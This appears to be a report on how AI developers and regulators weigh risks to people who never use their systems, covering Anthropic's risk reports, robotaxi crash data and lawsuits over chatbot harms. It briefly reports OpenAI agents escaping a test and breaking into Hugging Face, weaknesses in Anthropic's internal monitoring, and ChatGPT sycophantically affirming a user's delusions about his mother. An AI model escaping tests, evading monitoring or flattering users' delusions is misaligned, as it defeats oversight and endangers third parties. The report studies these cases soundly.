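Faster AI progress could count as a harm or a benefit. It leaves less time to study dangerous models and pass laws, but Anthropic suggests that it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and bring powerful AI before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress is even more sudden. The test therefore requires judgement rather than calculation, because there is no total for the benefits and one of the harms might be a benefit.

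### What changed in August

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, reached the same conclusion with higher risk ratings.

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known weapons; low, with substantial uncertainty, for new ones | Low but not negligible |

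Part of the change came from doubts about the evidence. Axios reported that Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2, its internal-only model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability. The company also revised a February rating in the biological weapons section from "very low" to "low", according to Mowshowitz.

The scope of Anthropic's threat model for sabotage also changed. In February, it included innocent mistakes by an AI system in high-stakes settings, but in August, according to Mowshowitz, it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz objects that most of the harm that led up to the attack on Hugging Face was incidental to what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. It makes sense for researchers to separate mistakes from deliberate sabotage, because a careless model and a scheming one need different remedies. But the damage to the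 owner of a hacked website is the same either way, so a report on the risk to the public ought to cover both somewhere.

The August report also disclosed a serious gap in safeguards. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on 133 million chats with about 50,000 people working for outside contractors, whom Anthropic uses to gather human feedback on its models. The filters did not run because the chats were labeled for internal use. The gap lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk from that incident low.

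Mowshowitz's main worry, which Anthropic shares, is that similar mistakes remain undiscovered. An estimate of residual risk assumes that the safeguards are switched on. If filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check but fail to run on 2% of traffic, about 3% of dangerous requests get through, three times the rate expected from the filters' tests. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, since nobody outside the company was likely to find it.

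"Low" can also cover a wide range of danger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the risk from new biological weapons in three steps. Any one capable group has a 1–10% chance of trying to make something much worse than Covid-19, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5–20% chance of release per decade. Anthropic treats a total of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Those are the totals one gets for ten such groups:

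10 × 10% × 10% × 20% = 1 in 50

10 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 1 in 20,000

If a release killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 50 to 20,000 deaths a year. These figures seem to describe the whole danger, not just what Anthropic adds to it. If its models increased the danger by 1%, they would cause an expected 0.5 to 200 deaths a year. Even the low end of that range, a yearly chance of 1 in 20 million, is 50 times the HSE's limit if that limit is extrapolated to ten million deaths. Anthropic can therefore honestly rate a risk as low even when a safety regulator would consider it intolerable.

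### Whether a company's position can justify an outsider's risk

By August, Anthropic's list of benefits had grown. Mowshowitz's summary includes support for state safety laws, refusals to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software before releasing the model more widely. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic still finds that the benefits of deployment outweigh the risks it identified.

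Much of what Anthropic lists would reduce the same risks that its models add, and for the same people. This strengthens the case for counting these benefits, because the usual objection to weighing is that one person gets the benefit while another bears the risk. If Glasswing helps a software company fix a flaw before criminals find it, hospital patients are safer even though they never bought anything from Anthropic. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks give everyone a 10-in-a-million yearly chance of death, and that Anthropic's models add 1 to that figure while its influence on laws and on other developers removes 2. Everyone exposed then gains, because their risk falls to 9 in a million, and this satisfies even Hansson's demanding rule.

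However, a position is only a means to such benefits. An ambulance may break the speed limit to reach a dying patient. If an ambulance company also speeds when delivering parcels, because the income keeps its ambulances running, it has to show that it needs the income, that it cannot earn it at a legal speed, that it will spend it on ambulances, and that no slower company would do the same work. If each claim has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 41%. Anthropic's argument has a similar structure. Glasswing is the easiest part to accept because the company has already done it, whereas the value of future influence depends on how well the company will use it.

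The argument also applies only to risks that Anthropic must impose to stay at the frontier. Leaving filters off for eleven months did not obviously help the company stay there, so no amount of safety research elsewhere can justify it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it should not preserve its place at the frontier "at all costs". Outsiders could hold the company to this more easily if it named a level of risk at which it would give up that place. Without one, the company can respond to greater risks by adding more to the benefits section.

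### What outside evaluators check

Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The best-known outside check on the February report came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of its models automating research was very low.

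Anthropic argued that if Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, neither that model nor a weaker one was likely to automate research in any field. But Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer settle the question, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR found that the section making this argument did not adequately support its conclusion.

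Sixteen people are too few to reveal much disagreement, since as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed even if all 16 had given the same answer. The 16 also worked for the company whose risk they were assessing, and may have been poor judges of whether a machine could replace them. By August, Anthropic was using a test called CoBench, in which models diagnose real problems from the company's past. Model 2 solved 62.8%, below the 85% at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully replace its research staff.

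Automated research could make every other danger arrive sooner, so it matters even to pedestrians and patients who seem far removed from it. METR's review therefore helped non-users, but METR examined the evidence for one rating, not who would bear the risk.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers models that could automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of changes. The Trust did not request a review for the August report, but Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

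Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. The policy gives them these questions:

- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
- Is the reasoning sound?
- Do the reviewers disagree with any key claim?
- What else would reduce the risks?
- Were the redactions reasonable?

None of the five questions covers how many non-users are exposed, which groups face the highest risk, or whether those people benefit. A reviewer could raise these points under the second or fourth question, but could also answer all five without mentioning them. OpenAI's newer framework is even looser. Under it, the company "may" seek outside views on its risk assessment or safeguards, and the framework does not list affected people as a subject for those views.

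Evaluators gained much better access in the autumn. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such access can expose problems that evaluators would miss in a written report. Before the August report, a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

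The same access would let an evaluator study harm to non-users. The evaluator could use an agent's logs to count how often it changes a stranger's data, and incident records to count how many complaints came from people without an account. They could also ask why a threat model leaves out a group that the company's own researchers know to be at risk. None of this requires a new scientific method, but the developer would have to include it in the agreed scope.

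## Self-driving cars and the people around them

Self-driving cars provide the best data on AI risk to bystanders. In the United States, companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can compare its crash rate per mile with that of human drivers.

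### Two standards for release

Under the more common standard, positive risk balance, a company may release a self-driving car once it causes less harm overall than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) credits the term to a 2017 source by Udo Di Fabio, who chaired a German government ethics commission on automated driving. The commission made a positive balance a condition for licensing such cars. The paper notes that people usually apply the standard to deaths, although injuries matter too.

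The main argument for this standard is that more people die if release is delayed. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In that comparison, releasing the slightly safer cars early prevented more harm.

The second standard adds that no group of road users may end up worse off. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a lower total risk can hide a shift of risk onto pedestrians. They also argue that it doesn't excuse a car for driving in a way that would be negligent in a human.

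The German commission's ninth rule has a similar purpose for crashes that a car can't avoid. It allows programmers to try to reduce the number of injuries in general, but forbids them to offset one victim against another or choose between people by age, sex or health. It also forbids people who help create traffic risks to sacrifice people who don't.

A passenger who orders a robotaxi helps create the risk, but a child on the pavement does not, so the car must not swerve into the child to save the passenger. Cyclists are harder to classify because they create a little risk for pedestrians. It is also unclear whether a car counts as sacrificing pedestrians if it never swerves into anyone but drives slightly too close to the pavement thousands of times a day.

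### When total injuries fall but pedestrian injuries rise

Suppose a city replaces its human-driven taxis with robotaxis, which then cause the following injuries over 100 million miles.

| People injured | Human-driven taxis | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| In the taxi | 150 | 40 |
| In other vehicles | 180 | 110 |
| On foot | 50 | 80 |
| On bicycles | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 250 |

The robotaxis meet the standard of positive risk balance because they prevent 150 injuries overall, but they fail the second standard because pedestrian injuries rise by 60%. With the robotaxis, 180 fewer people in vehicles are hurt and 30 more pedestrians are. Someone who gives pedestrians extra weight could therefore still approve the release, unless they counted each pedestrian injury as worse than six injuries to people in vehicles.

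Whether the robotaxis achieve a positive risk balance depends on which harms the city counts. Suppose 1 in 200 injured vehicle occupants dies, compared with 1 in 25 injured pedestrians or cyclists. Expected deaths then rise from 4.45 to 4.75, so the same robotaxis fail if the city counts deaths.

The result on the second standard depends on how the city divides people into groups. Injuries to non-users as a whole fall from 250 to 210, so the harm to pedestrians shows up only when they are counted separately. But a regulator that divides people into too many groups is likely to get false alarms. If it checks 20 groups, none of them really worse off, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look worse off. The regulator should therefore choose the groups beforehand, based on how a car could plausibly endanger them.

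The strongest objection to the second standard is that it could block a release that prevents 150 injuries. That would be a serious loss if nobody could make the cars safer for pedestrians. But suppose driving more slowly near crossings would cut pedestrian injuries from 80 to 45 and cause five more injuries in other vehicles. Total injuries would fall to 220, and the robotaxis would pass both standards. The second standard is most useful when it leads a company to look for a change like this, which positive risk balance alone would not require.

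### An algorithm that distributes risk

A car's software distributes risk among road users whenever it chooses a path. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a method for doing this deliberately in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), and tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The algorithm estimates each person's risk on each possible path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. It then looks for the path with the lowest cost. A simplified version of the cost function is

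J = w₁ ΣRᵢ + w₂ Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + w₃ max Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is person i's risk and the second sum covers every pair of people. The first term measures total risk, the second measures inequality and the third protects whoever is worst off. The full method also considers who is responsible for the danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk.

Suppose a car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches.

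| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Total | Inequality | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Further out | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 4 |

If only total risk counts, the car passes close to the cyclist. If all three weights are 1, the weighted score is 32 for passing close and 17 for moving out, so the car takes the lower score and moves out. With w₁ = 1 and w₃ = 0, even a small weight on inequality (w₂ above about 0.08) is enough to make the car move out.

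Moving out puts the oncoming driver at greater risk, and that driver has not consented either. Any choice of weights will favour somebody, so the company should publish them. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) suggests that people may accept how a car behaves if its maker explains and justifies how the software distributes risk. It also warns of side effects. For example, a car might keep a greater distance behind vehicles that protect their occupants poorly in crashes. If those are mostly cheap cars with poorer owners, many people could see this as discrimination, even though its only purpose was safety.

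### Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below treat that human benchmark as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

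| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | about 13 | about 290 | 95% | 92–98% |

The airbag figure is the closest available measure of risk to passengers, although airbags also deploy in empty cars. By these figures, Waymo meets both standards for injuries. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists all seem much safer than they would be with human drivers.

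The human benchmark for injuries includes an upward correction because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 63 crashes with pedestrians and 44 with cyclists. Waymo's rates would still be 89% and 80% lower, so the correction doesn't explain the gap.

But the comparison leaves out some harm to bystanders. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers are limited in the same way. If a cyclist swerved to avoid a Waymo and fell, the injury would not count. The comparison also excludes cars waiting in legal parking spaces.

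The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The researchers found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians and with cyclists, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. The largest reduction was 96% (95% interval 87–99%), in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

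*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an analysis from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is less conclusive about bystanders. The researchers read the reports of driverless crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate for pedestrians (95% interval 0.03 to 1.69) and 1.19 times the human rate for cyclists (95% interval 0.38 to 3.69).

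Those two estimates are based on one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, so the true effect could be anything from a large improvement to a serious deterioration. Waymo's newer data are much more reassuring, but nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the analysis on all 271 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues also found that almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. An empty car has no passenger to injure, which lowers total injuries without making pedestrians safer, and this is another reason to report bystanders' injuries separately. Robotaxis could also add traffic, but if they have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

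### What the data can't show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included 1.1 fatal crashes. There were none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

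Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would still have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Pedestrian deaths are even harder to assess. If two of the six expected crashes would have killed a pedestrian, cars no safer than human drivers would have a 14% chance of killing no pedestrians.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap in the evidence by simulating fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulating past human errors can't reveal new errors that only a driverless car would make. The data on serious injuries are better evidence: Waymo had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of 58.

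### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose penalties, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent the car from braking for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

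Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to cover these weaknesses. It had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the operator that night was watching a television programme on her phone. People can't stay alert for hours while a machine does nearly all the work, a problem well known in aviation. Uber accepted the risk that an operator would miss an emergency, and most of that risk fell on pedestrians.

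The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber stopped testing for nine months, then resumed with two operators and the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It later sold the self-driving unit. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

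Positive risk balance would not have settled whether this test was acceptable, because an unfinished car without its supervisor may be far more dangerous than a human driver. The relevant comparison is between the test as Uber ran it and the same test with a second operator and working brakes. Uber already had both, so leaving them out was very hard to justify.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

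*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a September 2023 study in which cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. A month earlier, California had allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout the city at all hours, although the fire department had complained that driverless cars were obstructing its crews.

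On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over after a crash usually protects other traffic. Cruise had accepted the risk that the car might not know where the victim was, a mistake that could hurt only someone outside the car. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that had driven as far as Waymo's would have had between 3 and 27 such crashes.

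California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Lehner and Yeo see this as a case where one strange accident outweighed a large net benefit. They argue that organisations lose much more from a visible mistake that a human would not have made than they gain from mistakes that a machine avoids unnoticed. In their invented example of AI help with cancer scans, the benefit rises from 0.18 to 0.40, but the hospital's expected utility falls to about 0.15 once it counts the blame for errors the AI caused.

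Companies might abandon a safer technology to avoid embarrassment, which is a real danger for non-users, but it doesn't fully explain what happened to Cruise. The state also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video it first showed officials left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. A regulator can't rely on a company's good average safety record if the company hides its worst crash.

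### Tesla in Key Largo, 2019

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

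Tesla already knew that drivers could trust Autopilot too much. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for, and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and relied on warnings to drivers like McGee that people outside the car, like the couple beside the road, couldn't see.

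In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. According to the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla's share was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

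Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not pay punitive damages when the jury mainly blamed the driver and the company did nothing reprehensible. The Chamber adds that the law should not require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry.

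McGee's fault is a strong reason to hold him responsible, but it doesn't show that Tesla managed the risk well. The NTSB had warned about the danger of careless drivers. In December 2023, after a separate NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more alerts for inattentive drivers. Tesla still denies that it had a duty to do more to protect the couple.

### Waymo and schoolchildren, 2025 and 2026

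In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had likely been earlier incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

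According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August software update caused the problem by changing how Waymo's cars predict other vehicles' behaviour. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses, and after the update some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on because their software determined that they were blocking it. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a formal recall in December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

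By then, Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations. In one, a car started moving again while a student was crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when buses pick up and drop off children. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

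On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

Those five vehicles support Waymo's best argument. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and none of the incidents had involved a collision. But crash statistics are a poor test of this claim, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to Waymo's injury figures, however close it comes to a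 child. A better test would compare how often Waymo cars and human drivers pass the stopped buses they encounter, but the recall filing doesn't include those rates.

Caution would also have caused little disruption. Waymo could have kept its cars off the streets near bus stops for a few hours each school day until it had shown that the fix worked. Passengers would have lost some rides, while the children had no way to avoid the cars on their way to school. Even if Waymo's cars drove better than the average driver, that is a poor reason to refuse such a small precaution.

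A Waymo hit a child on 23 January near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how the nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road in front of the Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

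This crash is harder to hold against Waymo. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, University of San Francisco researcher Riggs pointed out that many people speed in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the child much more. But a careful driver might have slowed further beside a line of cars dropping off children. Federal investigators have to decide whether it is fairer to compare the robotaxi with the many drivers who speed or with a careful one.

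The school bus problem has lasted longer. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 recall had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

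## People harmed through other people's chatbots, image generators and agents

Nobody publishes figures like Waymo's for people harmed by someone else's chatbot, image generator or agent. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and courts have not yet tested many of the allegations.

| Case | What the developer had assessed | Risk that remained | Who was harmed without using the system | How it came to light | What changed |
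|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing of Suzanne Adams, 2025 | Voice misuse, forbidden content and four severe risks | ChatGPT could agree with a user's delusions | Adams | Her son's videos of his chats | OpenAI tried to make later models flatter users less |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026 | The shooter's account, eight months earlier | A banned user could open another account | Eight people killed, about two dozen injured | A newspaper report | OpenAI now tells the police in more cases |
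| Grok images, 2025–26 | Mainly weapons and attacks on infrastructure | Users could undress strangers in photos | Mostly women, and some children | The images appeared on X | X blocked some of these edits |
| False claim about Mark Walters, 2023 | ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts | Warnings reached only the user | Walters, though he proved no loss | A journalist checked the claim | A court ruled for OpenAI |
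| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | The test was itself part of the assessment | Agents could get out of the test | Hugging Face | OpenAI's admissions and METR's investigation | OpenAI monitors more of its tests and training |

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes hours of videos in which Soelberg scrolled through his chats with ChatGPT. The replies assured him that he was not mentally ill and affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him.

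The estate alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, into one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and described its work on recognising distress, but did not address the merits of the allegations. The public chats contain no discussion of killing Adams, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. The videos are strong evidence that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, but much weaker evidence that it caused the killing, because he was already unstable and might have attacked her anyway.

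OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* covers risks such as imitating people's voices and producing forbidden content. OpenAI rated the model low in three of its four categories of severe risk and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The persuasion tests measured whether the model could change people's political opinions, whereas the danger to Adams came from a chatbot that agreed with an opinion its user already held.

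OpenAI had some warning of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update validated doubts and fuelled anger, and that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that staff had discussed sycophancy "for a while" but had no specific tests for it before deployment. The concerns OpenAI named afterwards, such as mental health and emotional over-reliance, were mostly about the user.

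A federal judge has since distinguished the danger to the user from the danger to his mother. Soelberg's estate also sued OpenAI, which asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because it was so similar to the Adams case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that encouraging delusions in a way that leads to suicide is not necessarily the same as encouraging them in a way that leads to someone else's death, and that OpenAI may have known about one risk but not the other. Release assessments should also treat the two risks separately, because a test for suicidal messages could miss a user who feels well but believes his mother is a spy.

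The Adams suit has not reached a verdict. A San Francisco judge has grouped it with similar cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and staff had reviewed it. The staff did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

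The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Some of the safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on 30 lawsuits in which people who were at the school allege that the team responsible for OpenAI's public relations overruled the safety staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

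OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it were discovered today, because reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The company had started refining its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter. It might have caught this account if it had also rechecked old bans against the new criteria.

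Nobody can be sure that a report to the police would have prevented the shooting. According to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*, the police had already held the shooter under a mental health law, and the lawsuits allege that the authorities had once removed guns from the home. The police might have learned little from one more warning, or they might have taken it more seriously than OpenAI did because they knew about the guns.

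There is a serious case for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, the company reports 20 of the planners and 500 innocent users. Under a looser rule, it reports 40 planners and 5,000 innocent users. Each extra planner reported comes with 225 more mistaken reports, some of which may send armed police to the home of someone writing a crime novel. That would also endanger the novelist's family, who may never have used the chatbot. The looser rule still seems better if the police can check most reports with a phone call, but the case for it is much weaker if they respond to each one with a raid.

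### When the person in danger speaks up

Unlike Adams, who did not know about the chats, a woman who sued OpenAI anonymously in April 2026 had warned the company. She alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow it up or restrict the account. The man was later arrested and charged with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended.

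If what she says is accurate, OpenAI had better information about this danger than any automated system could have given it. A company can't act on every complaint automatically, because some people would make false ones to get an ex-partner's account blocked. But it could have a trained person check the chats within a day and pause the account only if the chats support the complaint.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two weeks after that order, describes whom the company may contact. OpenAI notifies the police about an imminent and credible risk to others, may notify parents about a distressed teenager, and plans to let adults choose a contact it can tell if they need support. Banned users can appeal. The document does not mention contacting the person a user seems likely to attack, or a way for that person to report a danger.

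### Other suits by people who were not the users

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

James Gates, from North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his suit among four that a legal advocacy group filed for individuals on 14 October, though later reports date it to 5 November. The other three concern people who used ChatGPT themselves.

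Gates says that in September 2025 he found a handwritten list of substances and doses, with reminders at the top to clear conversations and log out of ChatGPT. His wife was charged with attempted murder, but prosecutors dropped the case in April for lack of evidence, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. The suit alleges that she told the chatbot she was asking about a poisonous plant to protect herself, and that it answered her questions. OpenAI replied that it had banned the user and given information to the police.

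It is hard to write a rule that would stop such a plot without blocking harmless questions. Most people who ask whether a garden plant is deadly are probably parents or pet owners, and a toddler who has just eaten a leaf is a non-user who needs a quick answer. But a parent has no reason to ask whether the poison would show up in an autopsy, as Gates alleges his wife asked. A chatbot that considers the whole conversation could answer the parent's question and refuse the one about the autopsy.

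### Sexualised images made with Grok

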